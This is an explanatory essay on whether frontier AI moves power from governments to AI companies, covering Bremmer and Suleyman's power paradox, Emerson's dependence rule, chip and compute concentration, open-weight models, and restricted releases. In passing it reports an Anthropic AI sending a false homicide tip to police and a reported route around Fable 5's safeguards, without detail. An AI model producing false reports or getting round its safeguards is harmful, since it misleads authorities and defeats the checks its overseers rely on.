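# How AI may shift power between states and AI companies, and why policymakers may fall behind

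## The claim that AI moves power from governments to companies

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI systems, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These frontier companies also decide when to release a model, whom to sell it to and which requests it should refuse. Since 2021, some analysts have argued that this arrangement moves power from governments to companies, and that laws will come too late to reverse this. Others argue that governments are still more powerful and have merely been slow to act.

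Much of the disagreement concerns who decides what a frontier AI system may do. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 report by Fried for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes a dispute over this question between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company allowed to run its model, Claude, on the US government's classified networks. The contract ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. One federal court blocked the label, but another declined to suspend it. In Fried's reading, the dispute was mainly about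 authority rather than ethics. Democracies leave legislatures, courts and commanders to judge what counts as a weapon, or as human control of one, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier's terms of service to settle those questions.

### Models, weights and compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI, which is AI that can do many kinds of task. This definition is relative, and legislators need a firmer one. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Because that threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, it will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

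Those operations take compute, which is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights has the model, but a company can keep them on its own servers and sell access over the internet. It can then monitor how customers use the model, turn some of them away, or shut the service down.

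A company can instead publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. People often call such models open source, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training process. A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot reverse that decision. After publication, neither the company nor any government can control what the model may do, except by taking action against the people who use it.

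### Forms of power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. His definition misses cases where nobody resists because someone arranged the choices beforehand. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, called this structural power, which *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes as the power to shape the frameworks within which others operate. A frontier AI company can have this power over a government without ever giving it an order, because the company can set the price, usage policy and release date of its next model, and the government plans around them. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) covers both senses by defining power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable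 what the other does.

Lists of the forms that power takes vary. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, name five: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. (They also make a bolder claim than most, that some AI systems have themselves become centres of power alongside people, states and enterprises.) Epistemic and narrative power both concern what people know and believe, and if one treats them as a single form, four remain:

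- Economic power works through money, jobs and the supply of things that others need.
- Informational power comes from knowing what others do not, and from shaping what they see and believe.
- Coercive power rests on force, which in a modern state means police, prisons and armies.
- Rule-making power is the authority to lay down rules and to punish those who break them.

Frontier companies have economic and informational power but no police. They come into conflict with governments over rule-making, because a usage policy is effectively a rule. Chesterman (2026) makes a similar division in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, arguing that states keep formidable coercive and regulatory capacities while companies increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise needed to govern AI.

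If Chesterman is right, the claim that power "moves" from governments to companies is a little imprecise. A company can gain informational power without any government losing coercive power. But governments may become less able to use their coercive power well, because they do not know what to order.

### From the technopolar moment to the power paradox

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, gave the idea its usual name in "The Technopolar Moment", an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In a technopolar order, large technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, a short talk about the essay, Bremmer (2021) says he never thought of oil companies or banks in this way. He explains that they operate on territory that some government rules, well or badly, while technology companies built the digital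 space they operate in, write its rules and algorithms, and own the data. In a passage that appears in Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?*, he adds a second difference, which is that technology companies supply more and more of the products, physical as well as digital, that a modern society needs to run.

Bremmer's chief example in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* is the aftermath of 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the US Capitol. Within days, Facebook and Twitter removed a sitting president from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. Bremmer stresses that the companies did this on their own while Congress and the courts did not act. He also points to the Russian intrusion into US government agencies the year before, which was discovered by private companies rather than the National Security Agency.

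The intrusion is a fair example of informational power. The January example is weaker evidence than Bremmer suggests. It shows that companies control their own platforms and that losing access to one hurts a politician. But Trump kept every legal power of the presidency until his term ended, and it was the state that sent rioters to prison.

In 2021 Bremmer conceded that corporations exist because national laws create them, and that the servers, data centres, money and people behind cyberspace all sit on some state's territory. He called the companies' takeover of state functions "to some extent a policy choice". He also sorted the companies into three kinds. Globalists such as Apple want governments to leave them alone, national champions such as Microsoft align themselves with their home government, and techno-utopians expect the state to wither. A national champion adds to its government's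 power, so even his original theory allowed for companies and states gaining power together. Some international relations scholars reject the comparison between companies and states altogether. By 2025 Bremmer himself was writing of a fusion of the two, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*.

The 2021 essay was about social networks, online shops, payment systems and the cloud. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and a co-author from the industry, Mustafa Suleyman, applied its argument to AI. The argument has five premises, though they do not number them.

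1. Progress is fast. GPT-1, which OpenAI launched in 2018, had 117 million parameters; common estimates put GPT-4, five years later, at more than a trillion. The computation that went into the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. The EU, by contrast, took a decade or more to regulate online platforms.
2. The models are general, and therefore dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A system that drives cars can drive tanks, and one that diagnoses diseases might help someone to create a new one. A government cannot easily ban the dangerous product and leave the useful one on the market, because they are the same product.
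3. The models spread easily. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023. Open-source teams matched the performance of GPT-3 within three years, using models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Governments can restrict the chips that companies need for training, but a finished model runs on far fewer.
4. Outside China, a handful of companies alone understand and control the technology. They determine what the models can do, who may use them, how and where, and they guard their algorithms and computing power so closely that nobody else can follow.
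5. Rivalry rules out a pause. Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology, so each would regard a halt to assess the risks as one-sided disarmament.

Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that AI poses a paradox, because it urgently needs governing but also weakens those who would have to govern it. As models improve, governing AI becomes more necessary and more difficult.

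### How well the premises hold

The third and fourth premises are in tension, because if models spread to everyone, a handful of companies do not control them. Bremmer and Suleyman recognize this and write that the leading companies may keep their advantage, or many smaller developers may overtake them as open models multiply. In either case, they write, "the AI revolution will take place outside government."

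This last step is too quick. On the first branch, a regulator faces a few large companies whose offices, staff and data centers are known, which makes them about as easy to regulate as companies ever are. On the second, governments do lose control, but so do the frontier companies, because their position depends on having something that others lack. Power would become more dispersed rather than pass from governments to companies. Only the first branch supports the claim as people usually make it, and that is where states have the most means of control.

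It is still unclear which branch the world is on. Bremmer and Suleyman expected open versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lag at a few months, so the third premise holds more strongly than they claimed. But the frontier companies still have a lead, and even a few months is valuable when a new model can do things the last one could not.

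The fourth premise has held up less well. In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that for at least the next few years a handful of businesses would largely determine AI's path, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration began to dictate which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies had until then decided themselves. The report relies on two people who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC, and the White House calls participation voluntary, so it warrants some caution. If it is even partly right, the companies no longer decide alone who gets access, though they still decide what to build and how fast.

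*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. This does not refute the fifth premise, because strict limits are not a pause and the premise concerns governments, which can reject such a plea for fear of China. A bigger difficulty is that Bremmer and Suleyman drew only one of two conclusions from the rivalry. A government that regards frontier models as decisive in a contest with China has a reason not to slow its companies, as they concluded, but it has an equally good reason to take charge of what those companies make.

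Bremmer and Suleyman grant that the state may keep control in China, since the government has integrated the technology companies "into the fabric of the state". Two years earlier, in the opening paragraphs of a *Foreign Affairs* article, Bremmer had put Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent on the same footing as Amazon and Google. The exception weakens the argument more than Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledge. Chinese companies build fast, general, easily copied models too. If the Chinese state can still hold on to its companies, then the technology by itself does not weaken states, and the premises describe AI under governments that have chosen to leave their companies alone or find it hard to do otherwise.

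Suleyman had a commercial interest in the subject. When the essay appeared, he was chief executive of Inflection AI, which he had co-founded, and he had earlier co-founded DeepMind. The essay discloses his connection to Inflection, one of seven developers that had signed voluntary safety pledges that July, and says such pledges are no substitute for binding law. In asking for binding law, Suleyman was arguing partly against his own interest. But the essay also calls for companies to take part wherever governments negotiate about AI, and the best reason to include them is the fourth premise, that nobody else understands the technology. Outsiders cannot easily check that premise, and it deserves more suspicion than the growth figures behind the first.

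### States and companies can also strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel think that most writing on the subject wrongly treats states and technology companies as opponents in a zero-sum contest. They propose classifying individual actions by who acts, a state or a company, and whether the action raises or lowers the other side's power. This gives four modes. Within each mode, they distinguish political, economic and technical mechanisms.

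A state can strengthen companies through subsidies, lenient rules or priority access to chips and electricity. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and Trump signed it too. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document makes each company's board responsible for auditing that company and gives no government body the job of collecting reports or punishing breaches. The president's signature made self-regulation official policy. A state can also take back what it gives in this way. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how, weeks after the signing, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm,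 and that this was "not optional".

A state can weaken an AI company's control over its own products. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed an export control on them, a rule that bans supplying a technology to foreigners or requires a licence to do so. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees without US citizenship. It had no technical means of sorting customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, Fried reports. The government lifted the order some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let officials see future models before release.

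Companies can strengthen a state. Singh and Reuel give the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose R1 model matched leading American systems in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Chinese government services use DeepSeek's models, and so do surveillance systems that report to the security services. The company censors what its models say about the Tiananmen Square protests, the Uyghurs and Taiwan, as Chinese rules require. The state gains administrative capacity, a propaganda channel and a source of national pride.

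Singh and Reuel illustrate the remaining mode, in which a company weakens a state, with Meta, whose platforms Russian operatives used to interfere in the 2016 US election. Meta is their least convincing example because outsiders did the interfering, and Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot tell whether a company in Meta's position undermines a state on purpose or merely serves as a channel for others. Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use fits the mode better, because the company knowingly withheld something that its own country's armed forces wanted.

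Anthropic's relationship with the state went through three of the four modes in about eight months. The company added to the state's capacity when it brought Claude onto classified networks, constrained the state when it refused the new terms, and lost its military business when the state retaliated. A single measure of the balance of power between governments and companies would miss most of this, which is a good argument for Singh and Reuel's approach.

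Singh and Reuel's framework cannot add up the modes because it has no measure of how much power an action creates or destroys. It can show that influence runs both ways, but not which side gains power overall. They suggest that later work might compare AI companies' revenue with the GDP of states. This seems unlikely to help much, because GDP is what a whole economy produces in a year, most of which no government can spend, and neither figure captures force or knowledge. They also admit to leaving out second-round effects. For example, a company that helps a state watch its citizens strengthens that state today, but may leave it unable to govern without the company's technology in ten years. Their evidence comes mostly from 2023 to 2025, and they warn that over such a short period, an apparent loss of state power could turn out to be a delay while governments adapt.

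## Control of chips, computing capacity and models

Frontier companies and their suppliers control things that others need and cannot easily make for themselves, such as advanced chips, data centres and trained models. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, an essay in the journal *International Organization*, calls the resulting power infrastructural. A company has it when it can decide who uses AI systems, and on what terms, because it controls what those systems run on. Older multinationals influenced governments by lobbying, employing people and producing goods, Weymouth argues, whereas the leading AI companies do so mainly by controlling access. (The sociologist Michael Mann had used "infrastructural power" in 1984 for something quite different, the capacity of a state to organise society through its administration.)

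### How a scarce input becomes leverage

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The equipment costs far more than any one run. A cluster of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A data centre that draws a full gigawatt costs nearly $40 billion.

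Few organisations can pay this, so ownership is concentrated. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. The chip industry is even more concentrated. According to Weymouth, Nvidia supplies 92% of the GPUs in data centres. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, accounts for 65% of the world's output of chips manufactured to other companies' designs.

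Companies that own chips, computing capacity or models can set conditions on their use. Weymouth's main example is CUDA, the programming interface through which software runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia owns it and decides how it changes. No law requires anyone to use CUDA, but it has become the standard for AI development, and Weymouth regards it as a rule that one company made for a whole industry. He also regards OpenAI's usage and licensing terms as private rules with global reach.

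These two examples differ more than Weymouth acknowledges. OpenAI can cut off a customer who breaks its terms, much as a state can punish someone who breaks its laws. A programmer who avoids CUDA loses the tools and experienced colleagues that come with it, but nobody is punishing them. That is closer to what Strange called structural power, because Nvidia had already shaped the options that programmers choose between.

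Finally, users adapt to their suppliers by writing programs for CUDA, hiring people who know it, and building a particular model into their daily work. Each decision may be sensible, but each makes it more expensive to leave, so a supplier's hold on its customers can grow even if it never changes its terms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses that had built the models into their production work stopped in the middle of tasks.

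Weymouth's 92% figure covers only GPUs, so it overstates Nvidia's hold on AI computing as a whole. Google, for example, designs and sells its own AI chips, called TPUs. More importantly, building frontier models is not the main business of either Nvidia or TSMC. OpenAI and Anthropic need the chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, so the two companies' market shares are better evidence of power over frontier companies than of frontier companies' power over governments. Weymouth groups chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers together as "digital warlords", which can obscure how much power they have over each other.

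### The money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

Government research budgets are tiny in comparison. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that the US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. He contrasts this with the last century, when public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and early internet research.

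| Category | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | about $410 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| The same, planned | 2026 | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| US private investment in AI | 2024 | over $109 billion | Segal |
| US private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| US government non-defence AI research and development | fiscal 2025 | about $3.3 billion | Segal |

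Private investment in 2025 was about 87 times the federal research figure. This ratio is striking, but it compares different kinds of spending.

Capital spending buys assets that last for years. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. Capital spending also covers more than AI. Amazon invested $78.7 billion that quarter, including $51.1 billion in its cloud division, which also hosts ordinary websites and databases.

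AI companies use much of the money they raise from private investors to rent computers. That money can pay for servers already counted in Amazon's capital spending, so adding private investment to capital spending would count some activity twice.

The government figure is much narrower, covering only non-defence research and development and not the AI services that agencies buy. It is also a poor guide to what the United States could afford. The federal government spends around $7 trillion a year and could outspend any company on AI if Congress wanted it to, but most other governments could not. Segal quotes researchers at OpenAI who, in February 2026, thought it "plausible" that private spending on developing and scaling advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

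The spending shows how high the barrier to entry is, but not how much leverage a company already in the market has over a particular customer, because that depends on what the customer could use instead.

### The dependence rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out this point long before AI companies existed. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of describing people or groups as powerful in general. Someone may dominate one person and defer to another, so power belongs to a relationship, and it makes no sense to say that a company has power without saying over whom. Emerson proposed that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

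P<sub>AB</sub> = D<sub>BA</sub>

B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson insisted on including the cost of going elsewhere, and compared the idea to opportunity cost in economics. He gave only these directions and left the exact function to be settled by observation. If one is willing to put a value on each option, the simplest version is a subtraction:

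leverage = value of the supplier − value of the best alternative

Suppose a government department uses a frontier model that is worth 100 to it each year, after paying for it, and a rival company's model would be worth 90. If the first company withdrew its model, the department would lose 10. The company can therefore raise its price or impose conditions that leave the department up to 10 worse off, but if it asks for more, the department should switch to the rival. If the best alternative were worth only 20, the company's leverage would rise to 80, even though its own model would be no better.

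The same calculation can include the department's adaptation to the company's model. If the rival's model is worth 90 but switching to it would cost 15 in retraining and rewritten software, the alternative is worth only 75. The department's own past decisions have therefore raised the company's leverage from 10 to 25.

The company also depends on the department. Suppose it earns 30 from the department and could sell the same computing capacity to someone else for 28. Losing the department would cost it 2, so the department has a leverage of 2 over the company. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage, which in the original case is 10 minus 2, or 8. A shortage of compute shifts this balance towards suppliers, because other customers will take any capacity that one gives up. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded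 supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Emerson defined power as potential influence. It becomes visible only when one side demands something the other doesn't want to do, so a relationship without open conflict may still be very unequal. He also noticed that the weaker side often adjusts its wishes until the stronger side's demands no longer bother it. If a government department drops a project because a supplier's usage policy forbids it, and later forgets that it wanted the project, it feels more comfortable but still depends on the supplier as much as before.

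According to Emerson, the weaker side can become less dependent in four ways. It can want the supplier's product less, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the supplier, or join with others so that the supplier has nobody else to deal with. For an AI customer, these would mean keeping staff who can do the work without the model, maintaining a second supplier, becoming a buyer the company needs to keep, and negotiating together with other buyers.

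The subtraction measures only what a customer loses if one supplier withdraws while the others carry on. If every frontier company refused the same request, or raised prices together, the rival's 90 would no longer be available, and the relevant alternative would be the best model outside the group. Competition among frontier companies therefore does not protect customers from conditions that all of them share.

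### Rival companies and open-weight models

Competition among frontier companies has been close. In data from May 2026, the research group Epoch AI scored OpenAI's best model at about 159 on its capabilities index, Google's at 157 and Anthropic's at 156, with widely overlapping margins of error. A customer who lost access to one could have switched to another with little loss of quality. On this evidence, the market for models is closer to the worked example with 90 than to the one with 20, at least for customers who have not tied themselves to one supplier. The market for chips is closer to the example with 20, because Nvidia has no rival of similar size.

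Open-weight models matter most when the frontier companies all impose the same condition, because competition between those companies then offers no alternative. Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ a good deal, but all are under a year. Bremmer and Suleyman expected a gap of two to three years.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the true gap may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

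Other measurements are less favourable to open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely explanation is that models are better prepared for the public questions, either because developers prepare them deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. If so, the private tests measure the gap more accurately. The gap has also not clearly narrowed. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

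Still, even ten months is much less than two years, and it limits what the frontier companies can demand. If an open-weight model is worth 80 to the department in the example, all the frontier companies acting together have leverage of only 20. They also cannot withdraw this alternative once its weights are public.

A few months matter more for some tasks than for others. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the same coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. For customers with that kind of work, these models are worth nearly as much as Anthropic's.

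The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more in cyber operations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 that included 41 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. But a security agency with special access might, and it would lose a lot by falling back on an open-weight model. Frontier companies may therefore have considerable leverage over a government's cyber command while having little over its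 tax office.

Open weights also do not remove the need for chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer to run. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. An organisation that wants to run the published model but lacks the machines has to rent them, quite possibly from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and is then bound by the cloud company's terms instead of the model developer's.

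The protection also depends on developers continuing to publish model weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and by 3 December it was 93 days behind because it had not changed. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing, customers would keep the models they had, but the gap would grow for as long as closed models kept improving. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that future Chinese models may not be open, and an American government could restrict the use of those that are.

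### What the companies need from others

Frontier and cloud companies are also customers, so Emerson's rule applies to them. They need chips, and governments can ban chip exports or require licences for them. They need electricity, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that power and cooling infrastructure takes years to build. They also need sites for data centres, which usually require permits and some tolerance from local residents. In an American survey, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points over four months in 2026, and opponents came from both parties.

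Money does not always solve these problems quickly. Microsoft had both the funds and the customers for more capacity. It still cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering that capacity, Fitzgerald reports.

Investors also constrain AI companies. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier companies commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. The cloud companies are richer, but they have less to spare than they did. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, of about $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion the year before. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, most of which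 it must pay even if demand for AI falls. This makes it more dependent on keeping its customers.

Investors' caution limits how fast AI companies can accumulate computing power, but it doesn't give that power to anyone else. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a trillion-dollar fall in the Nasdaq 100 index partly to fears about AI spending, which it puts at up to $828 billion for five companies in 2026. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of its market value in one day in October, its worst trading day ever. Weak growth in its search business was part of the reason, so concerns about AI don't fully explain the fall. Investors also have no particular reason to make a company do what a government wants.

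Governments are better placed to ask for something in return. Weymouth lists energy, favourable policy and market access among the scarce resources that AI companies compete for, and he describes companies trading access to their systems for cheap power or investment in data centres. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the companies' authority "lies outside state control". A government that grants permits, regulates the grid and decides who may sell in its market controls several things that a frontier company cannot easily replace, especially if it is the American government. A small country has less to bargain with, because the company can build its data centre elsewhere and the lost sales would barely affect it.

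## Governments' dependence on what AI companies know and decide

A government that can easily swap one company's model for another's may still depend on both companies for information. Companies test their models before outsiders can use them, run their strongest models internally, and keep the logs of what those models did, so they are best placed to learn what a model can do and where it has gone wrong. Unless a law requires disclosure, they choose what to reveal, to whom and when. Segal warns that this information gap could leave governments unprepared for sudden advances, or unaware of weaknesses in systems they rely on.

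Governments depend on AI companies for three things, which are easy to confuse:

- Knowledge: officials cannot learn something important unless the company tells them, or they learn it too late to be of use.
- Services: a government uses a company's product and would lose something if the company withdrew it. The subtraction in the previous section measures this loss.
- Release decisions: a company's choice of who gets a model, and when, changes a government's situation even if that government buys nothing. If a company starts selling a model that is good at breaking into computers, every ministry with old software has a new problem.

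Competition among AI companies reduces governments' dependence most for services, since governments can switch providers, though switching takes time. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Competition does little to reduce governments' dependence on companies for information, since OpenAI cannot tell officials what happened on Anthropic's servers. It can increase their dependence on companies' release decisions, because if five companies can build a dangerous model and four hold it back, its release still depends on the fifth.

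### Starlink and the Crimea request

Ukraine depended on a company in all three ways before most governments had thought much about frontier AI. Within days of Russia's invasion in early 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX shipped Ukraine terminals for its satellite internet service, Starlink. Bremmer wrote for GZERO Media that this kept the country online and fighting. Some months later, Ukraine asked Musk for coverage near Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with drone submarines, and he refused.

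Musk declined to turn on Starlink coverage of Crimea, but he did not cut off existing coverage. An excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published in 2023, wrongly said that he had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reported that Isaacson soon withdrew the claim. In his correction, which Snopes (2023) reproduced, he wrote that Starlink had not covered Crimea, although the Ukrainians thought it did, and that Musk declined to enable it because he thought the attack would cause a major war. Musk then gave another reason, telling a conference that US sanctions on Russia barred him from connecting Crimea without government approval and that he would have done it if he had received a presidential directive, The Kyiv Independent reported.

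The correction makes Musk's act less drastic, because he refused to extend a service rather than cutting off soldiers who were using it. But it also means that Ukraine's forces had planned an attack without knowing where their communications would stop, and only SpaceX could have told them.

Bremmer sees the refusal as a case of an unelected billionaire changing the course of a war, and says even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind. If Musk was telling the truth about the directive, the US government could have made the decision itself and didn't. But the only evidence for his account is his own word, given well after the event and while he was facing criticism. An American president still had some means of ordering an American company to act, while Ukraine's president had none, so the refusal left Kyiv much more dependent than Washington.

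### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic faced a similar choice about who should have access to a powerful technology. When it launched Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic showed that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the company gave access only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. It also offered to help the US government defend against the risks of such models.

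By early June, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American government ones, was reported to be using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. American officials therefore had direct experience of the model, which the public did not, and could use it for attack as well as defence. A government without access was much worse off because it could install fixes as software makers issued them, but could not run the model on its own systems to find out which were at risk.

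Anthropic had no clear legal framework for such releases when it decided to withhold Mythos. The Cairo Review argues that by doing so, the company conceded the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential to release like ordinary products. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether officials would restrict models better than their developers would.

The US government took a limited step towards testing frontier models itself. In late May it pulled back an executive order on these models, and soon afterwards it issued a slightly modified version. The order rejects licensing in favour of a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, so that officials can test it under classified conditions.

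The government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June led Anthropic to switch both models off. The government had enough power to stop the release, but it seems to have relied on another company to tell it about the problem. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division alerted officials to a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic maintained was a limited problem that did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become something like regulators in this way. That would make governments less dependent on what AI developers tell them, but more dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell or invest in AI themselves.

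OpenAI also restricted a release that year. On 1 September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. A restricted release costs a company some revenue, but it also advertises how capable the model is. Officials who cannot test the model themselves have trouble telling how much of the decision is caution and how much is marketing.

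### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had "promptly" told the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

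The public had heard about the problem in pieces over the preceding days. On 2 December the NSA advised operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics from the older ones and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA already had a deadline of 1 January for part of this transition (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so the companies' findings accelerated an existing plan.

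Outsiders struggled to work out how serious the danger was. Two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum methods themselves, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, then wrote that his company had been briefed on "something" but that he could not share all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two very widely used families of methods. Meanwhile, American agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an effort to avoid repeating this confusion.

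The US government did fairly well here. It knew before the public, had a say in the timing, and could warn the people who run its own networks. But the companies chose to tell it, and neither mentioned a legal duty to report. They also withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported. The NSA has its own cryptanalysts and may have already known about some of the weaknesses. If so, the main thing the government learned from the companies was that others could now find them too.

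Other governments had less information. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and posed no immediate threat. A country that had received no briefing could follow the American advice and replace its encryption, but without knowing which part was weak.

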